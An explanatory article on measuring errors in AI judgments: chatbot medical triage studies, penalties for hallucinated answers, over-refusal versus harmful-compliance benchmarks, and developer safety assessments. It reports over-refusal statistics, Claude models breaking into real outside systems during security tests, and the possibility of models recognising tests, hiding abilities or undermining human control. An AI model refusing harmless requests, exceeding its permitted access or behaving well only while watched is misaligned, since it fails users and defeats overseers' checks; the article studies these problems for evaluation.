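It also matters which answers change. Claude's category changed in 11 of the 50 vignettes. Claude never recommended the emergency department for someone who didn't need it, and it gave a less urgent recommendation at least once for only three of the 25 emergencies. So at least eight of the 11 changes were between an outpatient appointment and staying at home, which is usually much less serious.

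Results were less encouraging with real patient records. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used records from a German emergency department and found that repeated answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. Only a prompt that led the model through the triage rules step by step produced substantial agreement with the nurses, and the researchers concluded that this kind of prompting appeared to matter more than a model's architecture or size.

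Some researchers avoid random variation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time. Gabriel and Olawuyi did this in their fever benchmark. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it can hide how close a decision was. A model that would otherwise choose "refer now" 51% of the time and "refer today" 49% of the time will answer "refer now" every time. People who use a chatbot through an ordinary app usually can't change this setting, so a test of that product should use the app's own settings.

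### The worst of several answers

If a model's answers vary, its average score can look good even though some of its answers are dangerous. This can happen on HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks which ones a reply meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the overall score is the average over conversations, all weighted equally. A message about chest pain therefore counts no more than one about a mild rash. A harmful reply can get a negative score, since only the final average is kept from falling below zero, but higher scores on other conversations can offset it.

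A worst-of-several score is meant to reveal occasional poor answers. Researchers ask the model each question several times, keep the lowest score for each question, and average those scores. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores fell by a third when researchers measured them this way, even though the leading models' average had doubled within a year. The Decoder, a news site, gives the averages as 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 and 0.60 for o3 in 2025.

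Companies still tend to report averages. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well as the company's latest frontier models on an aggregate of health tests. Their aggregate scores could be similar even if one of the models gave dangerous advice twice as often as another.

A worst-of-several score doesn't measure how often patients get bad advice, since most people ask only once. A model can be unreliable in two ways. Suppose Model A has a 5% chance of missing any given emergency, while Model B always misses the same 5 out of 100 and catches the rest.

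| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses when asked once | 5% | 5% |
| Emergencies missed at least once in ten answers | 40% | 5% |
| Emergencies missed by a majority of three answers | 0.7% | 5% |

The two models are equally dangerous to people who ask once, and running each test case once wouldn't reveal the difference between them. But a developer could almost eliminate Model A's misses by having it answer three times and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't reduce Model B's misses, so its developer needs to find out what the five missed emergencies have in common.

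Cai and colleagues report misses both per answer and per emergency. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the emergency in 5 of 75 answers (6.7%), and those misses came from 3 of the 25 emergencies (12%). Kimi 3.0 missed one emergency once, and the other four chatbots missed none.

Worst-of-several scores fall as the number of answers rises, so a worst-of-three can't be compared with a worst-of-ten. They are also more likely to reflect a grader's mistake. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as dangerous, about 18% of cases with ten safe replies will appear to include a dangerous one. A physician should therefore read the worst replies before anyone draws conclusions from them.

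### How many emergencies a test needs

START's perfect sensitivity for red after the California train crash was based on only two patients. Wisnesky and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as 16% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a rule that misses most of the urgent patients.

Suppose a hospital wants to show that a system under-triages fewer than 5% of emergencies, the limit that the American College of Surgeons sets for trauma. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no misses in n independent emergencies would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. If the system misses none of 59 emergencies, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that its under-triage rate is below 5%. If it misses any, the test has to be larger.

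| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to show under 5% | Emergencies needed to show under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The researchers have to choose the row before the test. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

Fifty-nine emergencies is also a minimum, and a good system would often fail a test that small. A system that misses only 2% of emergencies has a 30% chance of catching all 59. It would have a 63% chance of passing an equally strict test of the 5% limit that used 153 emergencies and allowed up to three misses.

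Few tests of AI triage are this large. In the urology study, four chatbots missed none of the 25 emergencies they each faced, but they could still be missing up to 11% of such cases. Small tests also make it hard to rank models. Qwen 3.8-MAX was right in 94% of replies and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81%, but the 13-point difference was not statistically significant after Cai and colleagues allowed for their 15 comparisons between models.

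Hospital records can provide far more cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. With so many visits, the confidence intervals are narrow. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, for example, was 0.467, with an interval from 0.457 to 0.476.

A narrow interval, however, accounts only for chance. Nedos and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong format, which removed 2.1% of cases for one version of GPT-5 and 9.6% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accuracy was 61.7% on the remaining cases. Counting the excluded answers as wrong would lower it to about 56%, a much larger change than the half-point margin of error from chance. Writing errors can also matter more than chance. In the paper's summary, Claude Sonnet 4 has the same kappa as DeepSeek, but in the results section its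 kappa is 0.402. The reference levels all came from 25 physicians at one hospital, so including more patients would not have removed the effect of any habits those physicians shared.

### Sixty-four answers from four vignettes

The calculation for 59 emergencies assumes that each one is a separate case. Running one vignette 59 times would not do, because a model that gets it right once will probably get it right again. Answers to the same case form a cluster, and statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

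design effect = 1 + (answers per case − 1) × correlation

The correlation here measures how much two answers to the same case tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if they do so no more often than answers to different cases, and 1 if they always do. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

The ChatGPT Health study had 64 answers to clear emergencies, 16 for each of four vignettes. If answers to the same vignette have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.9, or 14.5, so the 64 answers give about as much information as four independent ones.

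| Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 9.1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 |

The published counts of misses per vignette (13, 15, 5 and 0 out of 16) imply a correlation of about 0.6 between answers to the same vignette, though four vignettes are too few to estimate it well. If the 64 answers were independent, the 52% under-triage rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 64%. With a correlation of 0.6, the interval is roughly 13% to 90%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the four vignettes cover only two conditions.

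Ignoring clustering can also make a pattern appear where there may be none. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health's stated confidence could help to spot its mistakes. Confidence was significantly higher for correct answers when they treated all the answers as independent, but not when they allowed for differences between vignettes. The model seems to have stated higher confidence on easier vignettes, which doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same vignette.

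Cai and colleagues handled clustering properly by resampling whole vignettes to calculate their interval. Overall accuracy was 89%, with an interval from 83% to 94%. If they had treated the 900 replies as independent, the interval would have been 87% to 91%. The wider interval implies that the 900 replies carried about as much information as 114 independent ones, with a correlation of about 0.4 between replies to the same vignette.

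By contrast, Franc and colleagues report GPT-4's accuracy as 63.9% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the value the formula gives for 35,102 independent answers. With 90 answers per casualty and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the uncertainty would be about six times as large. GPT-4 would still look inaccurate, but the result of a comparison with another model could easily change.

Researchers with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on new cases. At a correlation of 0.6, ten answers to each of 100 cases provide only as much information as 156 independent answers, while one answer to each of 1,000 cases provides as much as 1,000. Researchers can then repeat a random sample of the cases to measure repeatability. Many answers to a single case are still useful for learning how a model handles that case, as with the 32 answers about the asthma attack.

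### How the mix of cases moves a pooled score

In the START study, GPT-4 under-triaged 3.1% of all the simulated casualties but 19% of the red ones. The pooled rate is low because only 35 of the 391 casualties were red and more than half were green, and the only way to under-triage a green casualty is to call them dead.

Real records have this problem too, because every department has its own mix of patients. Benning and colleagues compared their 16 models on 16,107 adults who walked into the German department between October 2023 and February 2024. The weighted kappa between models and nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The sample excluded people who arrived by ambulance, who are usually sicker, so level 1 patients were probably rare. A model could therefore miss most of them with little effect on its kappa.

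The best kappa in this comparison, 0.75, is much higher than the best in the Greek one, 0.47. Better prompting may explain some of the difference. But the Greek records also include children, the models were not all the same, and physicians rather than nurses set the reference levels. So the two figures don't show which department's patients a model would triage better.

If a report gives results for each urgency level, readers can work out how much the mix of cases matters. In the fever benchmark, half the cases were emergencies, 30% needed referral the same day and 20% could stay at the health centre. The last column below keeps each model's accuracy at each level but changes the mix to a more ordinary 5%, 25% and 70%.

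| Model | Emergencies correct | Same-day cases correct | Health-centre cases correct | Accuracy, benchmark mix | Accuracy, ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 8% | 78% | 68% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 53% | 63% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 52% | 95% | 46% | 81% |

The least accurate model becomes the most accurate by a wide margin, and its pooled under-triage rate falls from 53% to 16%, although its judgment has not changed. It still rates 77% of emergencies as less urgent than they are. A clinic that saw only the pooled figures from its own patients might wrongly choose this model because of them.

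### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals often ask authors to follow a reporting checklist. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing checklist for diagnostic tests. The adapted version has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. The table compares the items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* with what readers need to judge a triage test.

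| Subject | STARD-AI asks for | No item asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | What it was, why the researchers chose it, who labelled the cases, and whether they could see the system's answers | How often the labellers agreed |
| Direction of errors | A table of the system's answers against the reference standard, and the reasons for any cut-off | Separate rates of under-triage and over-triage, or a cost ratio |
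| Uncertainty | The intended sample size and the precision of the accuracy figures | An adjustment for several answers to the same case |
| Repeated runs | Any analyses of variability in accuracy | The number of runs, or how often answers changed |
| Case mix | Whether the cases match the intended patients | Results recalculated for those patients |

The cross-tabulation is the most valuable item, because readers can use it to calculate both error rates and weight each kind of error by how serious it is for them. The item on variability is weaker because it requires researchers to report only the analyses they did, so a study that ran every case once can satisfy it without reporting anything.

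*TRIAGE: Trustworthy Reporting and Assessment for Clinical Gain and Effectiveness of AI Models* recommends going beyond STARD-AI by measuring agreement between labellers and rescoring the system under alternative labels. In the ChatGPT Health study, these checks would have shown that the result depended heavily on whether the asthma patient was judged able to wait a day.

STARD-AI covers diagnostic AI in general, and many such systems always give the same output for the same scan. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 study of radiology papers, points out that older AI guidelines don't suit language models, whose answers can vary even when the input is identical. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models, deals more directly with prompts and has modules for different kinds of study. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus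 in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, which tested existing models, treated the items on calibration, training and clinical use as not applicable. Leaving out calibration would be a serious omission in a triage study, because calibration affects which threshold is safe.

Disclosing a choice doesn't show whether it affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM's items on prompts by stating that they had used one template and tried no alternatives. That is good reporting, but readers still can't know how much the result would change with different wording. Many studies disclose less. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, which applied the checklist to 23 studies, found that they often left out details of their prompts and seldom reported measures to make their work reproducible.

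A completed checklist does not guarantee complete reporting either. The STARD-AI checklist used for the table above comes from a real study, whose authors left the entries for sample size and error analysis blank. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions, so adding another dozen items might not help much.

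Much of the missing information would fit in the sentence that gives the main result. For ChatGPT Health, that sentence could include the number of vignettes and conditions behind the 52%, and the number of misses that concerned asthma.

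## Refusals, factual answers and safety assessments

AI judgments outside medicine can also go wrong in two directions. A chatbot can give a wrong answer to a factual question, or say it doesn't know when it would have answered correctly. It can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. People who assess an AI system's safety can likewise pass a dangerous system or hold back a safe one.

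### Answering or admitting ignorance

Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under this scoring, a model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday should guess, because a wrong date scores the same as "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each reply from 1 to 10, but it may still score "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains an invented fact.

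Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently, since developers optimise models for these tests. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t).

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t).

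This is above zero when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the stated threshold. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which must be a slip. With that penalty, answering would pay at any confidence above 67%.)

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
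|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The triage rule also applies here, with the penalty setting how many times worse a wrong answer is than a needless "I don't know". Unlike in triage, a higher penalty raises the threshold, because the worse mistake comes from answering instead of abstaining.

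Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-life harm of a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Their thresholds can therefore be arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. Researchers can still test whether a model can adjust its caution by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.9, for instance, at least 90% of the model's answers should be right, not counting abstentions. A law firm can't choose a model from these results alone, because it still has to decide how much a wrong answer would hurt its clients.

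It is also unclear how many models would adjust to the penalty. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, models answered nearly every hard question even when a mistake lost them 100 points. The scoring rule also penalizes all wrong answers equally, whether the error is in a birthday or a drug dose.

### Three leaders on one benchmark

Some benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite Kalai and colleagues' criticism as a reason for doing so in *AA-Omniscience*. Their employer, the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), released the benchmark and reports that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0. This scoring is equivalent to t = 0.5.

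The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026. In early November a different model led on each of its three measures.

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers, out of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Net score: right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers, out of all questions the model didn't get right | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

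Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. From these figures we can estimate how the two models would compare under other penalties for wrong answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
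| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable scores higher only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The last two rows are a little unfair to both models because they are calculated as if the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model that adjusted to a stated penalty of 9 would decline more often and lose less.

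The hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an August 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Its rate of 1% means that it gave a wrong answer to 1% of the questions it didn't get right, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Accuracy alone is also misleading, because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the leaderboard's benchmark was new, Claude 4.1 Opus held first place on net score with an accuracy of only 36%.

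Errors in the answer key matter more as the penalty for wrong answers rises. According to The Decoder, an AI agent generated the original questions from authoritative sources. Suppose 2% of the answers in such a key are wrong, and a model answers every question correctly. It would score 96 out of 100 with a penalty of 1, and 80 with a penalty of 9. At t = 0.99, where the penalty is 99, it would score −100, which is lower than the score of a model that declined every question. So a test's confidence threshold shouldn't be higher than the accuracy of its answer key.

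Scores also depend on the mix of questions. When version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Memorised answers seem to be less of a problem, because the average gap between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

Penalties don't always discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark in which work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Submitting nothing also gets no credit, so a model can't score lower by making something up than by abstaining.

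### Refusing too much or too little

Researchers should test the same systems on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score if all the requests are harmful, and a model that never refuses gets one if they are all harmless.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, calculated the share of harmless requests that each of 21 open-weight models refused and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. A harmless reply to a harmful request counts as safe, so a model can avoid giving an unsafe reply without refusing. These results are from OR-Bench, whose harmless requests look dangerous.

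| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of helping with harmful ones (−0.03). The different calibration thresholds that Al Hasan and Biswas describe can't fully explain this. If the models differed only in their thresholds, the ones that refused more would help with fewer harmful requests, and the correlation would be strongly negative. Some models must also be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen makes fewer errors of both kinds than Llama or Airavata, so it is a better choice than either for anyone who cares only about these two rates.

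Choosing among the other three requires an estimate of how common harmful requests are and a cost ratio, which here is the harm of one unsafe reply divided by the harm of one needless refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the rates in the table imply that DeepSeek does the least harm at ratios below about 18, Qwen between about 18 and about 54,000, and Falcon above that. If half of all requests were harmful, Falcon would be best at any ratio above 54. The boundaries would be lower with ordinary requests, which rarely look as suspicious as the ones in OR-Bench. The upper boundary is also imprecise, because the difference between 0.16% and zero could be a single reply if the test has only several hundred harmful requests.

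A ratio of 54,000 isn't absurd for some requests. One needless refusal in the study went to a person who wanted help making a website for debate about free speech. That person lost a few minutes, whereas a useful answer about making a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. But the study also counts it as unsafe when a model picks insulting adjectives for mentally ill people, which is bad but far less harmful. A single ratio can't fit both kinds of unsafe reply, so evaluators should report unsafe replies separately by how much damage they could do.

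The models above are small and dated. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tests newer ones on requests about national security and public safety. Claude and GPT models scored low on harmful compliance but varied in how often they refused harmless requests. Open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 tended to refuse less often and comply with harmful requests more often. Solar Open, a Korean model, rarely helped with harmful requests but refused about 19% of the harmless ones.

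*ROK-FORTRESS* treats harmful compliance below 15% and needless refusal below 2% as the ideal region, and no model reached it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model exactly at both limits would give 150 harmful replies and about 20,000 needless refusals per million requests. Although the percentage limit is lower for needless refusals, at that rate the limits allow far more needless refusals than harmful replies, just as the American College of Surgeons' limits for trauma allow far more false alarms than misses.

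Both studies plot one error rate against the other and leave readers to weigh them, rather than combining the two using a stated cost ratio. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that improving one aspect of responsible AI can make another worse, and that there is no framework for deciding which trade-offs to accept.

### Who decides that a request is harmful?

The people who build a benchmark usually decide which requests are harmful, and language models often judge the replies. Both can make mistakes. One request in Al Hasan and Biswas's study is for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. The study classes it as adversarial and counts a reply that lists benefits as unsafe, but the person asking might want to rebut the argument in a debate. More labellers couldn't determine the person's purpose, because the request doesn't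 include it.

Evaluators could treat requests like this as edge cases, accepting either a refusal or a careful answer and reporting which one each model prefers. Forcing these requests into one of two categories makes models that disagree with whoever wrote the label look worse.

Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the replies. Their results were very similar for needless refusals but differed substantially for harmful compliance. This makes sense, because it is easier to see that a model has declined than to decide whether what it wrote is dangerous. Measurement mistakes also matter more for harmful compliance than for needless refusals.

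The choice of requests can affect the result more than the choice of judge. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 4% of those in another benchmark, XSTest, and 3% of those in a third, BOLD. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe replies to 30% of OR-Bench's harmful requests. On ToxiGen, which consists of hate speech and related text about particular groups, its highest rate for any group was 0.59%.

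The average refusal rate can also hide who gets refused. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

A small change in wording can also turn an answer into a refusal. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals* (2025) criticises tests of needless refusal for scoring each prompt separately, and instead tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent to find out when this happens. A user whose harmless request is refused can often reword it and lose little. A malicious user can also reword a request, so scoring a model by its worst response to several wordings suits harmful requests better than it suits questions from patients, who mostly ask once.

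A needless refusal mostly hurts the person asking, while an unsafe reply often hurts someone else. So the developer or a regulator, not the user, has to set the refusal threshold for serious harms, and should state how much worse it considers an unsafe reply than a needless refusal.

### Judging whether an AI system is dangerous

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a *Risk Report* on the chance that its models could cause a catastrophe. Part of the report covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, partly because the company's own alignment assessment didn't find it.

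Three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

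Their doubt is about sensitivity, the share of dangerous systems that an assessment would recognise as dangerous. A clean result from a test with low sensitivity is worth very little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous before anyone tests it, and that the test wrongly raises the alarm about 10% of safe systems. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Sensitivity of the assessment | Chance the system is dangerous after a clean result |
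|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

If releasing a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold back any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A clean result would justify release only in the last row of the table, and someone who doesn't know the test's sensitivity can't tell which row applies.

Jurkovic and colleagues could accept Anthropic's conclusion while distrusting its methods because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk even if the assessment would have missed its misalignment. As models become more capable, this reason weakens and the conclusion depends more on the assessment.

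METR had raised the same problem earlier in the year, in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). The model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. Anthropic's August report acknowledges four limits, three of which are ways to miss a problem: models may hide abilities, may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, or may misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find.

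### Four known positives

To measure sensitivity, researchers need cases they know are positive. Triage researchers can find thousands of severely injured patients in a registry, but no such registry exists for dangerously misaligned AI systems. Anthropic does have a few incidents that are close enough to dangerous misalignment to be informative.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases. It missed the fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by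 an initial scan. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search found all four incidents, which is reassuring, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 40% to 100%. Even that interval is too narrow. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, with the same mistake in the setup, so they are more like one case than four. Because Claude reviewed the transcripts, the search could also have missed any kind of misbehaviour that Claude tends to excuse.

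The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its review of the sabotage report on that model, METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict that record. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, so a few weeks without a known incident can't be strong evidence that none took place.

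Researchers could create more positives by training models with hidden flaws and mixing them with ordinary ones. Auditors who didn't know which were which would try to find the flawed models. This would measure false alarms as well as misses. The planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, so the test would probably overestimate the auditors' sensitivity, but that estimate would still be better than none. If the auditors missed half of the planted flaws, they would have little basis for calling anything "very unlikely".

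### Where the comparison with triage breaks down

Safety assessors have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm without knowing whether a product is dangerous, and their two kinds of error hurt different people. A false alarm delays the product, which hurts the developer and anyone who would have benefited from it. Missing a real danger could hurt people everywhere, most of whom had no say. Because the developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm but only a small part of the harm from a miss, a developer left to itself has a reason to demand too much evidence of danger before it stops.

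Disaster triage also suggests using a simple early alarm followed by a second look. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. If the only consequence is a closer look, a false alarm does little harm, and the developer should set the threshold low.

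The comparison with medical diagnosis also fails because mistakes in safety assessments are harder to detect. A patient sent home with a torn aorta usually comes back or dies, so researchers can count the mistake. If a developer releases a misaligned system and no harm is reported, the system may not have had an opportunity to do damage, or nobody may have noticed what it did. If the developer holds a system back, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe.

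Patients also don't generally try to fool the nurse, whereas an AI system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Developers may also have trained the system, on purpose or not, to do well on the benchmarks meant to reveal problems. Cotra (2026) raises this second possibility in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A test's sensitivity can therefore fall from one model to the next even if the test stays the same, so an old estimate may not apply to a new system.

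Finally, the worst harms are too rare for assessors to estimate their frequency by counting them. By the calculation used earlier for emergencies, showing that fewer than 1% of releases end in catastrophe would take 299 independent releases without one. No developer has released that many comparable systems, and even one catastrophe could be unacceptable. Assessors therefore have to infer the risk from less serious incidents, deliberately planted flaws and the model's capabilities. Each kind of evidence requires an assumption about how it relates to a catastrophe, which running more tests cannot check.
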